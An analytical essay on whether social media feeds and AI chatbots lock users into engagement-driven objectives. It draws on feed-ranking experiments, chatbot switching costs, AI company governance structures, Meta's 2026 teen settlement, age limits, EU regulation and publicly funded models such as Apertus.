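Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the accounts people follow explain the difference. The algorithm showed more posts by conservative activists, and some users began to follow those activists. Users who later returned to the chronological feed would still see posts from them. At the end of the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm than in the feeds of those who hadn't.

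However, the evidence that the effect can't be reversed is indirect, because nobody in the experiment had the algorithm switched on and then off. The people who had it switched off had been using it before the study, usually because it was the default, while those who had it switched on had earlier chosen to avoid it. The second group was older, better educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for such differences didn't change the results, but people who choose to avoid an algorithm may also react to it differently. The estimates for switching it on come from only 1,206 participants, and the effects seem to be concentrated among Republicans and independents.

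A change can also last without locking people into something worse. A user can unfollow an activist with a couple of taps, and many of these users presumably liked what they read. The experiment found no significant harm to their well-being. By the standard of Liebowitz and Margolis, this is an early event with lasting effects, and whether it is bad depends partly on the observer's politics.

#### The Meta experiments

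The experiment on X offers a new explanation for an older null result. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. This changed the political content people saw and reduced the time they spent on the platforms, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or polarisation. Many readers took this as evidence that feed algorithms have little political influence.

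Gauthier and colleagues point out that those researchers only switched the algorithm off. If it had already influenced whom people followed, removing it for a few months would not undo that. Gauthier and colleagues' own experiment found no detectable effect from switching the algorithm off, which is consistent with this explanation. It is also consistent with a simpler one, that Facebook and Instagram are less political than X and their algorithms never had much effect. An experiment that put new Facebook users on different feeds from their first day would distinguish between the two explanations.

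Leaving a platform completely may do more than changing its feed. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which deactivating Facebook in 2018 reduced polarisation. In a larger experiment around the 2020 election, people who deactivated reported fewer net votes for Trump, but the effect did not meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

### Do AI products have the same hold?

A chatbot answers equally well whether or not the user's friends have an account, so the fear of missing out should be much weaker than on Instagram. Surveys of how much money people would need to give up these products are consistent with this for the typical user. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a median of about $11 a month for giving up all chatbots, whereas the median student wanted about $30 to give up TikTok or Instagram alone for four weeks. The comparison is rough because one survey covered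 adults in general and the other covered students.

A chatbot's memory of its users can still keep them from switching to a better rival. Suppose a chatbot is worth 10 a month to a new user, and its memory of their work and preferences adds 0.5 for each month of use, up to a maximum of 6. A rival is worth 13 to a new user, and its memory adds value in the same way. A long-standing user who switches gets 13 instead of 16 in the first month, is back to 16 in the seventh, and takes thirteen months to make up the loss. If users could transfer their memories, they would gain 3 a month from the start.

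This example also shows why frequent changes of market leader don't prove that users are free to move. If a user's current chatbot is likely to catch up within a year, staying makes sense even for someone who would pick the rival if starting afresh. Companies could overtake one another every few months while most of their customers stayed where they were.

Businesses can switch models more easily. A firm that reaches models through a service like OpenRouter can try a new one without replacing the rest of its software, though it still has to test whether its instructions work as well with the new model. A customer who has downloaded an open-weight model can also keep using it if its developer raises prices or withdraws it. But Demirer and colleagues found frequent changes of leader among business customers, so their findings can't show how much a chatbot's memory discourages people who use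 it at home from switching.

Habit could matter more than memory, since someone who opens the same app every morning may never compare it with another. In the experiment on X, 76 per cent of participants had been using the default algorithmic feed, even though the alternative was in the next tab. Some of them surely preferred the algorithmic feed, but a default still gives a large advantage to whoever sets it, and setting it differently would cost a company little.

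Competition between users could also trap people into using AI, even if they don't care what their friends use. In a class where only the top tenth get the best grade, a student may use AI because classmates do, and all of them might prefer that nobody did. Bursztyn and colleagues found hints of similar feelings about other products in a survey of 500 Americans. Among iPhone owners, 91 per cent wanted Apple to release a new model every other year instead of every year. But respondents had no money at stake, and unlike a status symbol, AI can also help people do or learn more. Asking students or office workers the same question about everyone leaving, with real money at stake, would show whether they feel trapped by AI.

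### Leaving a firm without leaving its objective

Competition between AI companies mainly protects people from being stuck with one supplier. The critics worry more about an objective that every supplier shares. A person who switches feeds leaves the first company, but will probably be treated much the same way if both feeds rank posts by predicted engagement.

At the University of Chicago, more than 800 undergraduates agreed to limit TikTok and Instagram to an hour a day for two weeks. Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues found that for every 10 minutes the students cut from those two apps, they spent 8.6 minutes more on other social apps. In earlier studies of people who gave up an app alone, between 9 and 41 per cent of the time went to other social apps. The Chicago study had no randomised control group, and Nomo supplied data for it, so the figure needs confirmation. If it holds up, groups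 can leave a particular app together fairly easily, but they move to another app of the same kind and spend much of the saved time there.

A change of owner doesn't necessarily change what a feed promotes either. Gauthier and colleagues note that an earlier study found Twitter's algorithm favouring right-wing content years before Elon Musk bought the company. Musk replaced much of the management, but the algorithm still favoured such content in 2023. This doesn't prove that the algorithm's objective was the cause, since Musk may have wanted that result too.

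Firms can usually change a ranking formula without persuading anyone else to move, so they are not locked into an objective in Arthur's sense. X did this when it raised the weight on replies to friends' posts. More often, an objective stays in place because the firm's income depends on it. Between 2019 and 2021, Instagram tested hiding the number of likes on posts. According to Donaldson, research on the test found that hiding likes reduced loneliness and negative feelings. Instagram still made hidden likes an option, although it could have made them the default without waiting for its rivals or its users. A possible reason, based on the model by Akerlof and his colleagues, is that competition for likes can enlarge a network even while it makes the users worse off.

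A user can sometimes change an AI model's objective without the company's consent. Someone with the skill and the computers to retrain an open-weight model can choose what to reward, and can stop rewarding users' approval. But most people use finished apps, and can only choose among the objectives that companies have built into them. If two chatbots compete on price and ability but both learn from thumbs-up ratings, a user tired of flattery would gain little by switching between them.

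## Can the objectives be changed, and what happens when they are?

Users may have little choice among objectives, but companies, courts and governments can change them. If a better objective survives in practice, the old outcome wasn't locked in. Taxes on automation and laws to control the pace of AI development are still mostly proposals, so the evidence comes from experimental feeds, unusual company charters, lawsuits, rules for children and public spending.

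### A less hostile feed

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested a different ranking on X without the company's help. Their browser extension intercepted each participant's "For You" feed and sent it to a server, where a language model checked political posts for eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democracy. These included support for political violence, distrust of other people and opposition to working with the other party. Posts with at least four of the signs counted as hostile, and they made up about a tenth of all the posts participants saw.

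The experiment lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans completed it. After three days without changes, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others. Control groups kept their usual feeds.

| Compared with the control group | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts seen | −91% | +23% |
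| Warmth towards the other party (0 to 100) | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger while reading (0 to 100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while reading (0 to 100) | −3.7 | +4.4 |

Both groups moved in the expected direction. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few can have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. But removing nine-tenths of the hostile posts made people only 2 degrees warmer towards their opponents, and the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to 4 degrees. The differences in anger and sadness didn't show up in the survey after the experiment.

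In this first version of the study, neither group changed its time on X, its reposts or its likes by a statistically significant amount. *Science* published a revised version in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. According to ScienceBlog, people with less hostile feeds spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts, though they reacted to a slightly higher share of the posts they saw. The Decoder also reports a small fall in time and likes. X would therefore probably lose some engagement if it made its feed calmer, but a week is too short to tell whether users would get used to the change or gradually leave.

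### Five feeds over six months

A much larger trial lasted long enough for people to adjust. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) held a competition for new ranking algorithms, chose three of the entries and added two of their own. They tested all five from September 2024 to February 2025 on 9,386 people who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a computer.

Two of the algorithms moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and one of these also moved down posts with insults and outrage. Another replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would find valuable. "Challenging Stereotypes" recommended posts in which liberals took conservative positions or conservatives took liberal ones, and "Add News" inserted reports from 95 credible news organisations of varied political leanings.

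The researchers measured polarisation with an index that combined questions about warmth towards each party with questions about befriending the other side's supporters. They also asked about good and bad experiences on the platforms.

| Effect in standard deviations | Polarisation | Quality of users' experience |
|---|---|---|
| All five algorithms together | −0.027 | −0.038 |
| Constructive posts up, hostile posts down | −0.042 | Not significant |
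| Add News | −0.044 | −0.068 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Not significant | −0.064 |

A change of 0.027 standard deviations is tiny, enough to move someone from the middle of the range to about the 49th percentile. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 degrees, which Stray and colleagues compare to reversing about two and a half years of the long-term American trend. Part of that came from people feeling less warmth towards their own party, which is less clearly an improvement than feeling more towards the other.

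Polarisation was also one of ten outcomes that the researchers had planned to test. If the ten were independent and none had really changed, the chance that at least one would pass the usual test of significance would still be 40 per cent. The polarisation result is more credible because the estimates for all five algorithms were in the same direction and Piccardi and colleagues found something similar. The new feeds had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for opponents or support for political violence.

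#### Would a company lose users?

On average, the new algorithms reduced time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but increased time on X by 0.32 minutes. If X was trying to maximise time spent, it had missed a ranking that would have increased time spent and reduced hostility, like the company in the opening section whose design was stuck at a score of 5.

Stray told the psychologist Tom Stafford that the team doesn't know why X was different. In *Another algorithm is possible*, Stafford guesses that X had made its feed so infuriating that participants found the new ones a respite. X decided in 2026 to favour replies to friends and said this greatly reduced ragebait, which is consistent with Stafford's guess. However, the extension worked only on computers. Participants who disliked their altered Facebook feed could have switched to the app on their phones, and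 some of the extra time on X could have been time they would otherwise have spent on it on their phones.

Stray and colleagues conclude that economic trade-offs don't rule out healthier algorithms. For Facebook, that depends on how much money its owner, Meta, is prepared to lose. If a typical user spends 30 minutes a day on the site, losing 0.37 minutes is a fall of 1.2 per cent, which the user would hardly notice. But if all of Meta's revenue fell in proportion, the company would lose about $2.5 billion a year, enough to matter to a manager whose bonus depends on revenue.

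The choice of algorithm also matters. Add News reduced polarisation as much as any other, but users had a worse experience. Moving constructive posts up and hostile ones down reduced polarisation nearly as much without significantly worsening users' experience, so it seems the best candidate for a company to try. If a platform adopted it for everyone, politicians and influencers might also write less hostile posts to reach people. The experiment couldn't test this because it changed what participants saw but didn't change anyone else's incentives.

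#### Who decides what counts as hostile?

In both experiments, the researchers chose the goal and a language model decided which posts served it, so users did not get feeds they had asked for. One of the eight signs that Piccardi and colleagues used was opposition to cooperation between the parties, and a voter might have good reasons for opposing it. The extension moved a post only if it showed at least four of the eight signs, but whoever sets such a list for a whole platform has considerable power over political debate.

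Letting users decide would avoid that problem but might not reduce the hostility. The feeds that Milli and colleagues built from people's own choices contained about as many attacks on the other side as Twitter's did. A company that wants fewer attacks may therefore have to overrule some of its users.

### Can a company's charter change its goals?

AI developers have tried to weaken the profit motive through their own corporate structure. Anthropic and OpenAI's main company are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter.

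The law doesn't set how much weight each of these should get. A decision is safe from challenge if the directors were well informed, had no conflict of interest and reached a conclusion that some person of sound judgment could approve. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, so someone harmed by a chatbot can't sue under this rule. The shareholders need at least 2 per cent of the shares, or $2 million worth in a listed company if that is less. The legal form therefore protects directors who give up some profit, but does little to make them do so.

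Anthropic added a Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and hold a special class of shares that lets them elect some of the directors. Under the original plan, they would start by electing one director out of five and eventually elect a majority. The trust has more influence than a statement of purpose would, because directors who ignored the mission could lose their seats. But a large enough majority of the other shareholders can rewrite the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

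OpenAI had a stricter limit on profit and gave it up. From 2019, its non-profit parent controlled a company that capped investors' returns, at up to 100 times their money for the earliest investors. Anything beyond the caps belonged to the non-profit. In October 2025, a restructuring replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the company and a right to more shares if the share price rises steeply over many years. Microsoft held about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the rest.

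The foundation still appoints OpenAI's directors and can remove them. The attorneys general of Delaware and California also obtained a condition that directors consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns, on questions of safety and security. This goes further than the general law on public benefit corporations. The foundation's safety committee can stop a model's release.

#### What have these structures decided?

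The clearest test came under OpenAI's old structure. In November 2023 the non-profit's directors, who owed no duty to investors, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Directors elected by investors would have been much less likely to do this. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave, with jobs available at Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days. The directors could legally remove a chief executive, but they couldn't run the company without its staff, many of whom had a financial stake in it.

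OpenAI's non-profit status had a more lasting effect in 2025. The company had planned to end the non-profit's control, but dropped that part of the plan in May after discussions with the two attorneys general, who supervise charities in their states. Their involvement mattered because a charity can't simply hand its assets to investors.

Corporate structure is harder to credit for the delays that both companies accepted in 2026. A developer with an ordinary charter would also have reasons to secure a dangerous model, and Moonshot, which relies on venture capital, weakened its model's hacking skills. The Long-Term Benefit Trust's most visible acts have been its appointments to the board. It may have more influence in private, but outsiders can't distinguish that from the influence of founders who already wanted to be careful.

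The main objection to giving trustees or a foundation more power is that they may use it badly. Investors lose money when a company makes things nobody wants, but trustees with no financial stake lose none if they delay a useful medicine because they misjudged a risk. The public can't vote them out either.

### What Meta agreed to change

Instagram used to let users choose whether to hide like counts, but a lawsuit has now forced it to hide them from teenagers. In 2023 a group of American states sued Meta, alleging that it had designed Instagram and Facebook to be addictive and had misled the public about the harm to children. The trial began on 18 August 2026. Eight days later Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories, without admitting wrongdoing, and the judge approved the deal the same day, according to Daily Journal.

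The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main terms for users under 18. Meta must hide like counts, ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery and block notifications at night and during school hours. It must also offer a feed that doesn't use personal data to choose posts. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children* (2026) adds that the apps must interrupt teenagers after 15 minutes of continuous use, and again after 60 and 90 minutes. Some limits will tighten if competitors such as TikTok and YouTube accept similar terms.

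| | Meta alone | If its rivals accept similar terms |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit, unless a parent lifts it | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Night-time block, unless a parent lifts it | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Meta's total payment | $12.2 billion | Up to $17.1 billion |

*Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) reports that Meta's revenue was $201 billion in 2025. Meta will pay the settlement over ten years, so even the higher total averages about $1.7 billion a year, less than 1 per cent of that revenue. The changes to the apps may therefore matter more than the payments.

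#### Is this a new objective?

The settlement mostly restricts how Meta can pursue engagement, but it leaves engagement as the objective. A daily limit changes the company's incentives somewhat, because Meta can't get more viewing time from a teenager who already uses Instagram for two hours. But Meta still benefits from raising another teenager's use from 30 minutes to 90. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) quotes Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, who points out that the settlement doesn't address infinite scroll, which keeps loading posts so that a feed never ends.

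The non-personalised feed comes closest to a change of objective, but teenagers have to select it. Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat of New York University, interviewed in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026), calls this a missed opportunity. Few people change default settings, and the alternative is a chronological feed, which users tend to dislike. Rosenblat would have preferred feeds based on topics and people that users choose.

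#### Why the rivals matter

A teenager who reaches the limit on Instagram can open TikTok, just as the Chicago students who cut back on two apps spent most of the time they saved on other apps. The clause about rivals addresses this problem, since Meta accepts stricter limits only if its competitors face them too. Conditional promises like this can solve a coordination failure.

The deal gives TikTok and YouTube little reason to join, however. They gain viewing time while Meta restricts itself, and joining would cost them money, so the companies seem to be in a social dilemma. According to Meta, about $5.3 billion of its payments will be released only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar safeguards and together pay the same amount. (Meta's figures are slightly higher than the states' because they seem to include a separate award to Texas.) Daily Journal reports that the judge doubted whether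 these payments would ever come due. The parties replied that states were already suing the other companies or preparing laws that could impose similar terms.

The settlement still counts against the strongest version of the critics' second premise, that no firm can restrain itself unless all its rivals do. Meta accepted a two-hour limit without waiting for its rivals, though it was facing the threat of a verdict and, according to the privacy organisation EPIC, had been hit with a nearly $1 billion judgment in New Mexico that month. The case shows that liability can change products one company at a time, but it doesn't suggest that Meta would have accepted the limit voluntarily.

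#### Objections, and a shortage of results

Meta has to determine users' ages to apply these rules. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jackson that this would require much more data collection and surveillance of everyone, including adults. Ruane also fears that limits on sexual content could hide information about reproductive health or LGBTQ+ identity. The teenagers who would lose access to this information may be the ones least able to ask a parent for an exemption. The judge raised the opposite worry about teenagers whose parents can't or won't supervise their accounts.

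Critics also see regulatory capture. Meta has urged its rivals to adopt similar measures, and James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Bansal and Hendrix that Meta is trying to shift the industry to strict age verification. A company of Meta's size can afford such a system much more easily than a new competitor. Meta would owe an extra $5 billion if its rivals joined, so this would be an expensive way to capture a market, though it may still be worth the money.

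There is little evidence yet about the effects on teenagers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Meta had up to six months to introduce the new features and up to a year for some others, such as age checks. An independent auditor with access to internal data will assess whether the measures work, but Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute says the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. If so, parents and researchers may never see the best evidence on whether two hours was a sensible limit.

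### Age limits and rules on addictive design

Australia went further and applied one rule to all the major platforms. Since 10 December 2025, companies including Meta, TikTok, Snapchat, X and YouTube have had to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from holding accounts, with fines of up to A$49.5 million. Children and their parents face no penalties. Many of the American students in the TikTok experiment said they would pay for something close to this, with everyone leaving together.

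In January 2026 the Australian government announced that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, more than two for every Australian aged 10 to 15. The companies could clearly act quickly once the law required it, but the figure doesn't measure how many children stopped using social media, because some had several accounts, some opened new ones and others could watch videos without logging in. Surveys in the following months found that many under-16s still had accounts. The ban could even be harder on children who obey it if most of their classmates don't.

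The effect on well-being will be difficult to measure because the rules changed across the whole country on the same day, leaving no control group. Researchers could compare children just below the age limit with those just above it, but a 16-year-old whose younger friends have disappeared from Instagram is affected too. Researchers also need to count what children lose, since an online group may be the only one available to a teenager in a remote town with an unusual interest or illness.

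European law regulates the design of platforms more than the age of their users. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks from their products, and to offer a recommendation system that doesn't rely on profiling the user. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

The law has changed at least one product. In 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain, with a scheme that rewarded users for watching videos and liking posts with points they could exchange for vouchers. The European Commission opened a case in April because TikTok hadn't first assessed whether the rewards would be addictive. TikTok suspended the scheme within days, and in August it made a binding commitment to withdraw it from the EU permanently.

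This was an easy case because TikTok gave up a new feature in two countries and kept its main feed. A more ambitious case followed in February 2026, when the Commission reached a preliminary view that infinite scroll, automatic playback, notifications and highly personalised recommendations in TikTok's main app broke the law. Removing these would affect the company's income much more, and would also take away features that many users like. Users could already refuse profiling, but most people keep the default feed, so this option is likely to achieve much less than changing the default would.

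### Paying for neglected results

Restrictions can stop a company from doing harm, but they don't give it a reason to make something that nobody can sell at a profit. An advance market commitment is a promise, made before a product is available, to pay for it if it meets a published standard and customers want it. In the earlier example, the health service could pay the maker of project Y for early diagnosis in this way.

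Donors used the idea for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that killed hundreds of thousands of young children a year, mostly in poor countries. The vaccine sold well in rich countries, but its makers had little reason to build factories for customers who could pay only a few dollars a dose. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to give the makers more reason to build them.

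Companies that joined had to supply doses for ten years at no more than $3.50 each. In return, donors added $3.50 to the price of early doses until the company had used up its share of the $1.5 billion fund. That share equalled the percentage of the target, 200 million doses a year, that the company promised to supply. A company that promised 30 million doses a year, or 15 per cent of the target, could collect 15 per cent of the fund, or $225 million. It would get $7 for each of its first 64 million doses and $3.50 for each of the other 236 million, an average of $4.25.

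GSK and Pfizer each signed up for that amount in 2010, and the Serum Institute of India later joined with a cheaper vaccine. In 2020 the economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder estimated that the programme had helped immunise more than 150 million children and saved about 700,000 lives. Some of these children would have received the vaccine anyway. The economists made a rough comparison with the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment, and found that pneumococcal coverage in poorer countries caught up with the world average nearly five years faster.

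One comparison between two vaccines can't establish how much of that was due to the commitment. Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, objected that donors were overpaying two large companies for vaccines that were already profitable elsewhere. A lower price might have been enough, but the donors couldn't see the companies' costs, and no factories would have been built if the offer had been too low. The vaccines were already at or near the end of development in 2009, so the programme is good evidence that a commitment can expand production, but much weaker evidence that it can direct research towards an unsolved problem.

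The buyers must also be able to describe success in advance. That is fairly easy for a vaccine, which has to protect against known strains of a bacterium. If a government promised to pay for an AI tutor that raised test scores, developers would have a reason to teach to the test, and the government would have replaced one poor proxy with another. It could pay for results several years later, such as whether pupils finish school, but developers would then need enough money to operate until they were paid.

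### Can governments build the alternative themselves?

Switzerland avoided the need to set a price by funding its Apertus AI model directly. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They published the model, the training methods and the means to reconstruct the training data, which commercial developers rarely do. The training data excludes websites whose owners had opted out. They trained the model to answer contested questions using a written charter of civic values instead of relying only on what users approve of.

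Training the larger Apertus model took about 6 million hours of processor time. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that would cost about $12 million, not counting salaries, failed attempts or running the model after training. Many governments could afford this, but leading companies spend far more on a new model, which helps explain why Apertus was behind the best commercial models from the day it was released.

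Apertus's use is hard to measure, because anyone can download and run it without telling the developers. Businesses can also access it through the telecoms company Swisscom. There is no evidence that it has nearly as many users as ChatGPT. It may be most valuable to hospitals, researchers and public offices that need to inspect a model or keep their data in the country, and they can benefit even if most people never hear of it.

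The usual objection is that officials will choose the wrong project or keep funding it after better ones appear. Commercial open-weight models already give users much the same independence, with higher performance and no cost to Swiss taxpayers. However, their developers can stop releasing new versions, as Alibaba did when it kept the weights of Qwen4-Max private in November 2026. A public team that still knows how to train a model offers some protection against that, but not much unless it keeps training new ones.
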